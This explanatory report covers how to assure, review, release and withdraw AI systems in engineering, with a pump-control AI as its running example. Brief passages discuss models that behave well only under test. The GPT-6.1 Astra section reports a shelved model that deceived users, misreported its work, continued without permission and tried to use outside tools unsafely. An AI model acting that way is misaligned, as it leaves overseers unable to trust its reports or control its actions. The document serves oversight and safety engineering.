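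One proposal replaces understanding with six conditions: a defined area of use, outputs that someone can check, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to challenge decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing approval. Each condition scores 1 if the deployment meets it and documents it adequately, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so excellent monitoring cannot make up for having nobody responsible. If no one can check the outputs, the AI may still advise an accountable person but may not act alone.

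The analogy with surgeons has weaknesses. Examiners know a great deal about how people make mistakes, and a surgeon who is good at one operation is unlikely to fail absurdly at a nearly identical one. Konrad and colleagues themselves stress that AI can fail in this way. Every copy of a model may also make the same mistake on the same day, which two surgeons rarely do.

The institutions that are supposed to replace understanding can also be missing. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices authorized in the United States, in which the documents for only 62 (9%) included a forward-looking study of performance after release. They argue that monitoring should therefore be a condition of approval. The finding also means that regulators have often approved opaque systems without one of the safeguards the argument depends on.

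A harder objection is that a model might have learned to behave well only while people are testing it. Konrad and colleagues agree that inspecting the model's internals is probably the most direct way to detect this, and they would require inspection where no other method can provide the evidence. But they reply that detecting a problem inside a model does not necessarily allow anyone to correct it.

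How far the argument holds for a plant depends on how much of its operation engineers can test. If the tests were adequate and the guard works, the owner can run the pump AI in weather the tests covered without knowing how it chooses a speed. To run it in hotter weather, the owner would need more tests or a model simple enough for engineers to predict what it will do there.

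## Deciding what human review can be relied on to catch

The owner could let the pump AI run in weather hotter than the tests covered if an operator approved each speed first. That approval would be a safeguard, like the limiter, so the owner needs to know what share of the AI's mistakes an operator would catch.

In the recorded cases, the AI chose a wrong speed 3% of the time. At 20 proposals a day, operators would see 140 a week, about four of them wrong.

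| Share of wrong speeds that operators catch | Wrong speeds that reach the pumps in a week | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 219 |
| 50% | 2.1 | About 110 |
| 90% | 0.4 | About 22 |

Most of these errors would only waste electricity. If the AI also issued one damaging command in every 100 decisions, operators would have to catch 99% of those commands to replace the limiter. Operators who caught 90% would let through ten times as many as the owner allows.

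### How often people catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount information that contradicts it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of the experiments closest to plant work. In it, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, diagnosed faults in its valves and sensors, and ordered repairs. One group of 14 worked unaided. The other 42 had an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis, and the researchers warned them that it could be wrong and that they should check it.

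The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 24 (57%) detected the error and 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the contradiction, but they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. The students who caught the mistake slowed down. A log showing that operators opened the right screens is therefore weak evidence that they checked properly.

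The aid was still useful, because students who had it diagnosed nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. If aided students kept catching 57% of the aid's wrong diagnoses, they would make fewer mistakes overall as long as the aid was wrong less than about one time in five. But each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the experiment measured the response to a first failure. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues cite, people who had never seen the aid fail in training relied on it more. Operators' training should therefore include wrong proposals.

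Most of the recent experiments come from medicine. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study by Morey, Rayo and Woods in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern for a series of patients. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, their performance fell by more than 100%.

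Experience makes reviewers less likely to accept a wrong AI suggestion, but many still do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

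Other studies found less bias or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that matched their work. The survey suggests that much of the effect may come from participants who had no reason to check carefully. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task and still showed bias.

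Evidence from control rooms is more limited. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) reports that an AI decision aid can improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload, but that they may become less aware of the state of the process as they come to depend on the aid. The participants in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant, were mainly master's students in chemical engineering. A plant owner therefore cannot apply a detection rate from published research to the plant's own operators.

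### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested whether people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. The tasks included judging whether a product review was positive and answering law school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Tan cites this result as a warning about relying on human acceptance.

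In the Ohio State study, some participants saw notes from the AI that pointed out relevant patient data, but the notes had very little effect on their ratings, even when the data did not support the AI's prediction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

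Explanations can help when they make checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if verifying the AI's answer took little effort compared with solving the task alone. For the pumps, an operator can't check "55% is the most efficient speed for present conditions", but can check "55% because the water is at 44.0 °C" against the guard's thermometer in seconds, and would find the fault if that thermometer read 48.5 °C.

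Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. An operator could read the instruments and enter a speed before seeing the AI's proposal. If the operator entered 75% and the AI proposed 55%, the difference would be hard to overlook. This extra step removes much of the labour saving, so the plant might use it only in hot weather or for large changes in speed. Hard cases are a sensible place to start, because *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports two studies in which people relied on AI appropriately in easy decisions but became much more over-reliant in difficult ones. It also reports that over-reliance grew with repeated use, even when each use was brief. The rate at which an operator catches errors in the first week may therefore be too high an estimate for the sixth month.

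### What a reviewer needs

An operator can catch a wrong speed only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it means for the pumps | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes to compare each proposal with the readings | The operator approves proposals to keep up |
| Independent information | A thermometer and flow meter that the AI does not use | A frozen sensor misleads both the AI and the operator |
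| Competence | The ability to choose a safe speed without the AI | The operator cannot tell a bad speed from an unusual good one |
| Authority to refuse | Permission to switch to the existing controller without asking anyone | The operator approves doubtful speeds to avoid an argument about lost savings |

The time condition is easy to meet at first but can easily fail as each operator takes on more plants. If a proper check takes five minutes, one plant's 20 daily proposals take 100 minutes to check, spread over three shifts. If the company puts one operator in charge of ten plants, that operator receives about 67 proposals in an eight-hour shift and needs more than five and a half hours to check them, on top of other duties.

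Competence can also decline while the AI is in use. The students in the 2012 experiment later went back to working without help. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than they had been at the start, while those who had carried out the repairs themselves had improved. Pump operators who only approve speeds may need regular shifts in which they choose the speeds themselves.

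### What happens when the work doubles

Software engineers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it is merged into the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records on 802 developers to study what followed. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and AI had written about 90% of them.

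| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. This suggests that the capacity for careful review stayed roughly fixed while the demand for it grew.

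An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they note that many defects, incidents and maintenance problems do not show up as reversals. The stable rate could mean that the AI's code was good, that automated review caught what people missed, or that some faults had not yet come to light. An engineering firm whose errors appear only after construction could not wait for later reversals to show whether its reviews were working.

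*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations and found that AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to have a human review. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

Automated review can relieve people of routine checks, but an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI whose work it checks. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models in which Kim and colleagues found that larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

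### Why reviewers' impressions are weak evidence

Operators' own accounts of how well they check the AI's proposals are not reliable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that compared developers' impressions of how AI affected their speed with measurements. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

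The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, but it calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

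The gap between impression and measurement is harder to dismiss. Respondents to a survey published in May reported a median threefold speedup from AI (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, and METR suggests this may be because they knew about the gap in the earlier trial. That trial measured time, not the ability to spot errors, but operators who feel sure they check every proposal may be just as mistaken.

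### Measuring detection with seeded errors

The plant can measure the detection rate by putting deliberately wrong speeds among the AI's proposals and counting how many the operators reject. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The software must discard these wrong speeds even if an operator approves them, so that they never reach a pump.

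Suppose the engineers replace two correct proposals a week with wrong ones. To support a claim that operators catch at least 90%, with 95% confidence, the operators would have to catch 29 in a row, because

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

That would take about 15 weeks. If the engineers planned from the start to allow one miss, they would need 46 seeded errors, or 23 weeks. A claim of 99% would need 299 catches in a row, which would take almost three years. Small tests support only weak claims. If operators caught 14 of 20 seeded errors, the measured rate would be 70%, but the result would support a claim of only about 49%.

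Seeding errors more often would shorten the test but make it less realistic. Two seeded errors a week raise the share of wrong proposals from 3% to about 4.4%, while twenty a week would raise it to about 17%. Operators who keep finding errors are likely to look harder than they normally would.

As in tests of the limiter, the seeded errors have to resemble the AI's own. The engineers can copy its past mistakes, such as the low speed it chose when its thermometer froze. They should seed errors on every shift and calculate a separate catch rate for each shift.

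If the seeded errors are realistic, the engineers can also estimate how many real errors got through. If operators catch half the seeded errors and, over ten weeks, reject 21 proposals that really were wrong, then about 42 real errors probably occurred and about 21 reached the pumps.

Seeding is especially useful for rare mistakes. If the AI issues one damaging command in 10,000 decisions, one will occur at the plant about every 500 days, and most operators may never review one. Ordinary service would therefore provide almost no evidence of whether they would recognize such a command.

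### Choosing a check for each unit of work

Human review is not the best check for every task. Tan divides engineering work into units and assigns each one a form of AI participation with a matching kind of assurance. He applied this framework, published in October 2026, to the wing spar.

| Type | Who does the work, and what check applies | What the arrangement establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
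| A | AI produces the work, and a fixed check accepts or rejects it | Accepted work meets the written specification, if the checker is sound | A program that draws a part |
| B | AI produces the work, and a score decides whether to accept it | The error rate among accepted work is below a stated limit, with stated confidence | Summaries of routine inspection records |
| C | AI advises or drafts, and an authorized person decides | An authorized person released the work | A choice between design concepts |
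| D | An established conventional tool does the work | The proven method stays in place | A stress calculation |
| E | People do the work without AI | No AI output contributed | A site inspection |

To choose a type, engineers first ask whether AI would add anything to a unit. If an established tool already does the job well, they keep it. If AI can usefully produce the work, they look for a fixed check. If there isn't one, they look for enough similar cases to calibrate a score. Type B needs many expert-marked examples, because the 3/p rule applies to it too. It also covers only the model version that engineers tested, and it cannot cover a one-off design.

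Type C requires a named person with the authority to decide, a record of what that person did, and a record of the reasons, the evidence consulted and the AI's contribution. Tan explicitly makes no claim about how likely work released this way is to be correct. Asking the reviewer to judge the work before seeing the AI's advice is optional. A firm that uses Type C for important work should therefore also measure what its reviewers catch.

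If the evidence for any unit's conditions is missing, the team does that work using the existing process without AI. This rule prevents a team from labelling a task "human review" and starting before it has chosen a qualified reviewer.

Tan has tried the framework only on the wing spar. That trial did not use Type B or compare the error rate with that of an ordinary design process, so there is no evidence yet that the framework reduces mistakes.

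### A licensed engineer in responsible charge

The engineering profession already has a rule about who must take responsibility for a design. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, whose model law guides licensing in US states, defines "responsible charge" as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. The National Society of Professional Engineers expects the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion. In its view, reviewing documents that someone else has prepared is not enough if the engineer was not involved in the design.

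Professional bodies have applied the rule to AI. In a 2024 policy statement, the American Society of Civil Engineers said that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a professional engineer's judgement. The same year, the National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics board considered the case of an engineer who used AI to produce design documents and gave them only a cursory review. The documents contained misaligned dimensions and left out required safety features. The board found that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI in itself.

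The rule secures two of the conditions for effective review. A licensed engineer has legal authority to refuse to seal a drawing, and the licence is evidence of general competence. The risk of losing the licence also gives the engineer a reason to check carefully, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with accountability.

The rule does not guarantee the engineer enough time or independent information to check the work, and it does not set a minimum rate for detecting errors. An engineer who used to supervise 20 calculations a week and now receives 60 from an AI has the same legal duty for each one but a third of the time to check it. The employer has to limit the volume, provide separate tools for checking, and measure how many deliberately planted errors the engineer finds.

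The rule may not apply to the pumps. Many US states exempt engineering work that a manufacturer does for its own products or plant, and the shift operator who approves a speed usually doesn't need an engineering licence. The plant's owner would then have to name the person responsible and give the operators written authority to refuse.

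## Deciding on release, expansion and withdrawal

The pump owner now has a log of test decisions, a tested limiter, decision records and a measured rate at which operators catch errors. The owner still has to decide whether the AI may run the pumps, and an assurance case brings the evidence together for that decision. In it, the owner states a claim, explains why the evidence supports it, and records reasons why the explanation might be wrong.

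### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote assurance case templates for a British defence laboratory, covering autonomous systems that use machine learning. In their terms, a claim is an assertion about a property of the system, and it becomes an assumption if nobody justifies it. Evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

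No test can directly support or refute the claim "the system is adequately safe", so engineers replace it with a more precise claim and divide that into subclaims until they have evidence for each one. For the pumps, the main claim might be that version 2.3, with its guard and operators, carries out at most one damaging command per 10,000 decisions while the outdoor temperature is between 5 °C and 25 °C.

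| Subclaim | Evidence | Reason for doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI issues at most 1 damaging command in 100 decisions | 370 logged decisions with none damaging | The log does not show what the speeds would have done to a pump | Engineers tried every speed on the simulated plant |
| The limiter stops at least 99% of damaging commands | It stopped 370 realistic ones in a row | The test commands may differ from this version's mistakes | Engineers based them on version 2.3's own errors |
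| The AI and the guard do not fail together | They use separate thermometers | The thermometers may share other equipment | None yet |
| The existing controller can take over at any time | It took over in all 12 drills | Every drill took place under a light load | Engineers repeated the drills under a heavy load |

The argument multiplies the first two rates to reach the owner's limit, which is valid only if the third subclaim is true.

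The reasons for doubt in the table are called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a damaging command that the limiter let through. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

Suppose a reviewer traces the cables and finds that both thermometers send their readings through the same input module. Maintenance records show that the module froze three times in the past year and kept repeating the last reading from each thermometer. The existing controller runs the pumps faster than necessary, so the freezes did no harm and nobody investigated them. The AI saves electricity by running the pumps more slowly, which leaves less margin if the module freezes again.

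If one of the three freezes had led to a damaging command, the rate would have been 1 in 7,300 decisions, which is above the owner's limit. Every test result is still correct, but the owner can no longer multiply the two rates. The owner therefore only logs the AI's commands, without carrying them out, until electricians have wired the guard's thermometer directly to the guard. The engineers then freeze the module on purpose and check that the guard takes over.

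Bloomfield and colleagues note that calculating how much a doubt should reduce confidence is still a research topic. Reviewers often judge instead whether a doubt is still significant. The case should record who made that judgement and why.

### Why an average is a poor release rule

Some organizations score each kind of evidence and combine the scores. Suppose two plants propose to release a pump AI, and each proposal gets scores for test results, the limiter, operator training and the fallback. Both score 20 for the fallback because the existing controller often failed to take over in drills. The pass mark is 60.

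| Decision rule | Proposal X: 95, 90, 40, 20 | Proposal Y: 95, 95, 95, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 61, pass | 76, pass |
| Geometric mean | 51, fail | 64, pass |
| Lowest score | 20, fail | 20, fail |
| Hard block for an unreliable fallback | Fail | Fail |

The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. It penalizes a low score more than the arithmetic mean does, but Proposal Y still passes even though its fallback often fails. Using the lowest score instead prevents this, but it treats every category as critical, so an untidy manual could stop a release. A hard block applies only to conditions the owner has named in advance, and no score can offset it.

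The ProofAgent Index, published in July 2026, rates an AI agent on its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and the organization's control over it, and combines the four scores using a geometric mean. Its author, Bousetouane, is affiliated with the company that develops it. By default, an agent needs 65 to be ready with caveats and 85 to be fully ready. A hard block, such as a critical safety failure or missing mandatory evidence, caps the result at 64. The report also gives the uncapped score so developers can see whether a blocked agent is improving.

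Bousetouane validated the index on 12 configurations, which combined three models, two fields (healthcare and finance) and either weak or strong instructions and controls. He calculated each score from 25 adversarial test turns and then used 10 other turns to decide whether the configuration passed. Eight configurations failed, and the index ranked a passing configuration above a failing one in 98% of the possible pairs, counting a tie as half.

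The paper's results do not show that hard blocks helped. Every blocked configuration already scored below 57, so the cap changed none of the scores. Bousetouane reports that the behaviour score alone ranked the configurations less well, at 80%. But in his table, all eight failures scored about 52 or lower on behaviour and all four passes scored 96 or higher, so behaviour alone would have ranked them perfectly. The same company's software produced both the scores and the pass-or-fail results. The argument for hard blocks therefore rests on cases like Proposal Y, not on this experiment.

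Hard blocks cover only the conditions that someone thought of beforehand. Few owners would have listed "both thermometers use the same input module". A search for defeaters can find problems that nobody listed.

A completion percentage can mislead in the same way as an average. In September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), the driverless truck company Kodiak AI said its safety case for long-haul driving was 93% complete. That figure doesn't show whether the remaining 7% is routine paperwork or the evidence for emergency braking.

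### Releasing the pump AI in four stages

An owner can release a system in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "bootstrapping", in which the owner initially needs to justify confidence in a new system only for its first year, when few copies are running. Experience from that year then helps justify confidence for the next year, when more copies are running. In their example, a system with strong prior assurance needs about 10,000 failure-free hours of testing to support confidence in the next 100,000 hours. They warn that AI may not qualify for this tenfold gain because traditional methods cannot provide the prior assurance. For the pumps, that assurance would have to come mainly from the guard.

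| Stage | Entry condition | Stopping condition | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run alongside the operator, with commands going only to a log | The AI has passed its bench tests and has no connection that could move a pump | A logged speed would have damaged a pump | The existing controller is already running the pumps |
| 2. Advise an operator, who accepts or rejects each speed | The log has 370 decisions with none damaging, the limiter has passed its tests and is on, and operators have practised with wrong proposals | Operators catch fewer seeded errors than the owner's minimum | The existing controller sets the speed |
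| 3. Act within narrow limits: speeds of 50% to 80%, outdoor air from 5 °C to 25 °C | The owner has an answer to every serious defeater, and the existing controller has taken over in every drill | The plant carries out a damaging command, or a drill fails | The guard switches to the existing controller |
| 4. Act within wider limits: speeds of 40% to 90%, outdoor air from −5 °C to 35 °C | The log has another 370 clean decisions from the added conditions, and the limiter has passed tests in them | Any stage 3 stopping condition occurs, or monitoring shows a decline | The AI returns to stage 3, or to stage 1 if nobody knows the cause |

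The limiter is on from stage 2 because operators miss some errors. During stage 3, the AI's proposals for hotter and colder days still go to the log, which builds evidence for stage 4 without risking a pump.

Some of that evidence will be slow to collect. If very hot days make up 2% of the year, they provide only about 146 decisions a year, so collecting 370 would take two and a half years. The owner could permanently leave the pumps to the existing controller on those days and lose little of the saving.

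Moving back a stage should be easier than moving forward. Any operator on shift could be authorized to return the pumps to the existing controller, while each step forward would need the owner's written approval.

Similar stages work for AI in a design office. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use to tasks where a person confirms the result, such as finding similar past failures or extracting information from work orders. They would block irreversible actions until field use has shown that the controls work.

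### When old evidence expires

An approval applies to the configuration and conditions that the engineers tested. The owner should decide in advance which changes end it.

| Change | Evidence that expires | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the supplier replaces version 2.3 | The logged decisions and the limiter tests based on version 2.3's errors | Return to stage 1 |
| Data: a technician fits a different make of thermometer | Results that depend on its readings | Use the existing controller until the new readings match a reference thermometer and the fault tests pass |
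| Tools: new control software changes the units or message format | Tests of the connections and the takeover | Repeat them on the bench |
| Conditions: a new production line raises the heat load | The evidence that the tests cover normal service | Use the existing controller above the tested load |
| People: each operator takes on more plants | The measured rate of catching errors | Measure it again |

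An owner may not know that the model has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on language models that another company maintains and can update without notice. Their owners cannot freeze the configuration that the assurance case describes. A purchase contract can require advance notice and continued access to the old version. The plant's software should also check the version number before it accepts a command.

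Changing a model's instructions can matter as much as replacing the model. In Bousetouane's larger test of 10,000 adversarial turns, the middle of the three models failed on 0.5% of turns with strong instructions and controls and on 50% with weak ones. The most capable model failed on 49% with weak ones. The turns were designed to cause failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use, but the comparison suggests that a system is worth retesting after an edit to a prompt or a tool description.

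### Detecting decline and correcting its causes

Some changes are gradual and unannounced. As pumps wear and pipes collect scale, a model that fitted the plant last year may fit it less well. Damaging commands are too rare to reveal the poorer fit in time, so engineers have to monitor more common events, such as wrong speeds, guard takeovers and disagreements between thermometers.

Sequential monitoring updates a running score after each decision instead of waiting for an annual review. Suppose the AI normally chooses a wrong speed 3% of the time, and the engineers want to know if the rate doubles to 6%. They add 22 points for each wrong speed and subtract 1 for each correct one, but never let the score fall below zero. The weights come from comparing how likely each result is at the two rates:

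ln(0.06/0.03) ≈ 0.693 for a wrong speed

ln(0.94/0.97) ≈ −0.0314 for a correct speed

Each wrong speed adds about 22 times as many points to the score as each correct one subtracts. At an error rate of 3%, there are about 32 correct speeds for each wrong one, so the score usually falls back to zero. At 6%, there are only about 16, so the score tends to climb. If the alarm sounds at 100 points, it will take about ten days on average to detect a doubling of the error rate. It will also give a false alarm about once every 150 days if errors are independent. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay detection.

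After an alarm, the engineers need a way to correct the failure. Pan and colleagues recommend a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), an established method. Each report records what happened, how serious it was, which version was running and how many decisions the system had made. The engineers find the cause, make a repair, such as retraining a model or tightening a permission, and compare the failure rate before and after.

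That comparison depends on the number of decisions. Suppose the guard took over six times in the 1,000 decisions before a repair and twice in the 1,000 after it. If the repair had changed nothing, a split at least that favourable would still occur about 14% of the time. The engineers should observe more decisions before they conclude that the repair worked.

Even a clear improvement in common failures may not extend to rare, severe ones. Pan and colleagues analysed California's records, up to November 2019, of test cars leaving autonomous mode. Cruise's rate per mile fell by about 7% a month, while Waymo's was lower but showed no clear trend. Four years after those records end, Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars following a single accident.

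### Cruise's suspension in 2023

In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe, dragged them for several yards while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Bloomfield and Rushby think Cruise's poor initial response to the accident probably contributed to the severity of the decision.

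The human driver caused the first collision, but the Cruise car then did further harm by dragging the pedestrian as it pulled over, a common fallback for self-driving cars. A safety case therefore has to cover what a system does after an accident as well as how it avoids one. For the pumps, an equivalent failure would be a fallback to full speed that protects them from hot water but bursts a damaged pipe.

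The regulator did not wait for a statistically reliable accident rate. A single event can justify withdrawal if it shows a dangerous behaviour that could recur, or if the regulator can no longer rely on the company's reports. For the pump owner, a false or incomplete incident report from the supplier should be a hard block.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora Innovation, an American developer of automated trucks, used a safety case to prepare for the launch of its driverless service. In late 2023, it was working towards "closing" the case and planned to launch at the end of 2024, according to *Aurora announces 3Q 2023 results* (The Trucker News Staff, 2023). The service began in April 2025.

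Aurora has since expanded the service in steps. It says its first software release validated the route between Dallas and Houston, the second added night driving and the third added El Paso. The fourth, in February 2026, added rain, fog and heavy wind, and a 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Bad weather had restricted driverless operation in Texas about 40% of the time in the previous year. Aurora says it ran more than four million tests before the fourth release, but the number does not show how closely the tests resembled real roads.

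At first, Aurora's driverless trucks sometimes carried an observer at the request of a partner company. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported in October 2025, after the first 100,000 driverless miles, that Aurora was planning a fleet that would run without one. By October 2026, Aurora was reporting more than 500,000 driverless miles and planned to increase its fleet from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of the year, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads*. That mileage is less than 0.2% of the 275 million miles needed to support a claim about road deaths, so the safety case has to rely mainly on other evidence.

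Truck drivers must place warning triangles around a truck that has stopped on the shoulder. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the federal regulator now allows driverless trucks to use warning beacons on the cab instead. An association of independent truckers and several safety groups opposed the exemption. One of these groups, the Truck Safety Coalition, complained of a "scarcity of information" about the technology. Aurora's safety case may have justified the company's own decision, but outsiders can rely on that case only as far as they can examine its evidence.

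### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It was less likely than its predecessor to stop before finishing a task. That persistence helps with difficult tasks, but it is dangerous if the model keeps going when it lacks permission.

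According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the shelved model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. In an engineering office, an agent with these faults might report a check it never ran or change a drawing it had permission only to read.

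*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off. OpenAI did not let capability gains offset the failures, so the decision resembles a hard block. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, and the news coverage gives neither the scores nor the threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed the same tests.

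OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the deceptive behaviour and to use training that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It will still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. The training might remove the deceptive behaviour or only make it harder to detect, so a later version would need new tests as well as better scores on the old ones.

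### Whether assurance cases improve safety

The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. A well-organized document can make this confirmation bias harder to notice. The owner of the pump AI wants the electricity savings, the supplier wants the sale, and the engineers have spent months on the project, so none of them has much reason to trace the thermometer cables.

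Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the sources of doubt that a case should address. They suggest writing a counter-case, which tries to refute the claim. They also held workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. For the pumps, the person who writes the counter-case should gain nothing from the release. The owner could also plant a few false statements in a draft and count how many the reviewers find, much as the plant tests its operators with wrong speeds.

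Another criticism is that an assurance case can become paperwork that nobody uses to understand the system. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as a box-ticking exercise.

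Lee and colleagues propose tools that would update a safety case automatically with each new test result. These would keep the evidence current, but they could also make the document look current long after anyone had thought about its argument. A practical test is to ask the shift supervisor which findings would lead the plant to switch off the AI. If the supervisor cannot answer, the plant is not using the safety case to make decisions.

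The evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents is also weak. Organizations that write good ones usually have skilled engineers and careful managers too, which could explain a low accident rate. The same objection applies to many other recommended safety practices, and a plant owner who gave up assurance cases would still need some way to combine the evidence about the plant's safety. Writing the argument down plausibly helps other people find mistakes in it, but only if reviewers have the time and independence to look.

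### When waiting costs more than releasing

Delaying an AI's deployment can increase the risk of damage. Suppose the plant's records showed that the existing controller issued three damaging commands per 10,000 decisions, three times the owner's limit. Over the four years needed to test the AI without a guard, that controller would issue about nine damaging commands. An AI that just met the limit would issue about three, so waiting would result in about six more.

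Bloomfield and Rushby put road deaths in the United States at about 35,000 a year and say that the widely accepted safety target for self-driving cars is 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. They quote a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold improvement would be "nowhere near good enough" for the public. If cars ten times safer could replace all human drivers immediately, each year spent waiting for cars 100 times safer would mean about 31,500 avoidable deaths.

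This argument assumes that the new system is better, which is often in doubt. Showing with 95% confidence that the pump AI is no worse than this faulty controller would take about 10,000 clean decisions, or 500 days without a guard. That is a third of the time needed to show that it meets the owner's limit, but the owner would still have to run the test. The owner also has to measure the existing method properly. Lee and colleagues note that many AI systems are compared with people or older systems that nobody formally certified.

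As a third choice, the owner may be able to raise the existing controller's minimum speed. This would use some extra electricity, but it might prevent most of the damage this week while the AI continues through its stages.
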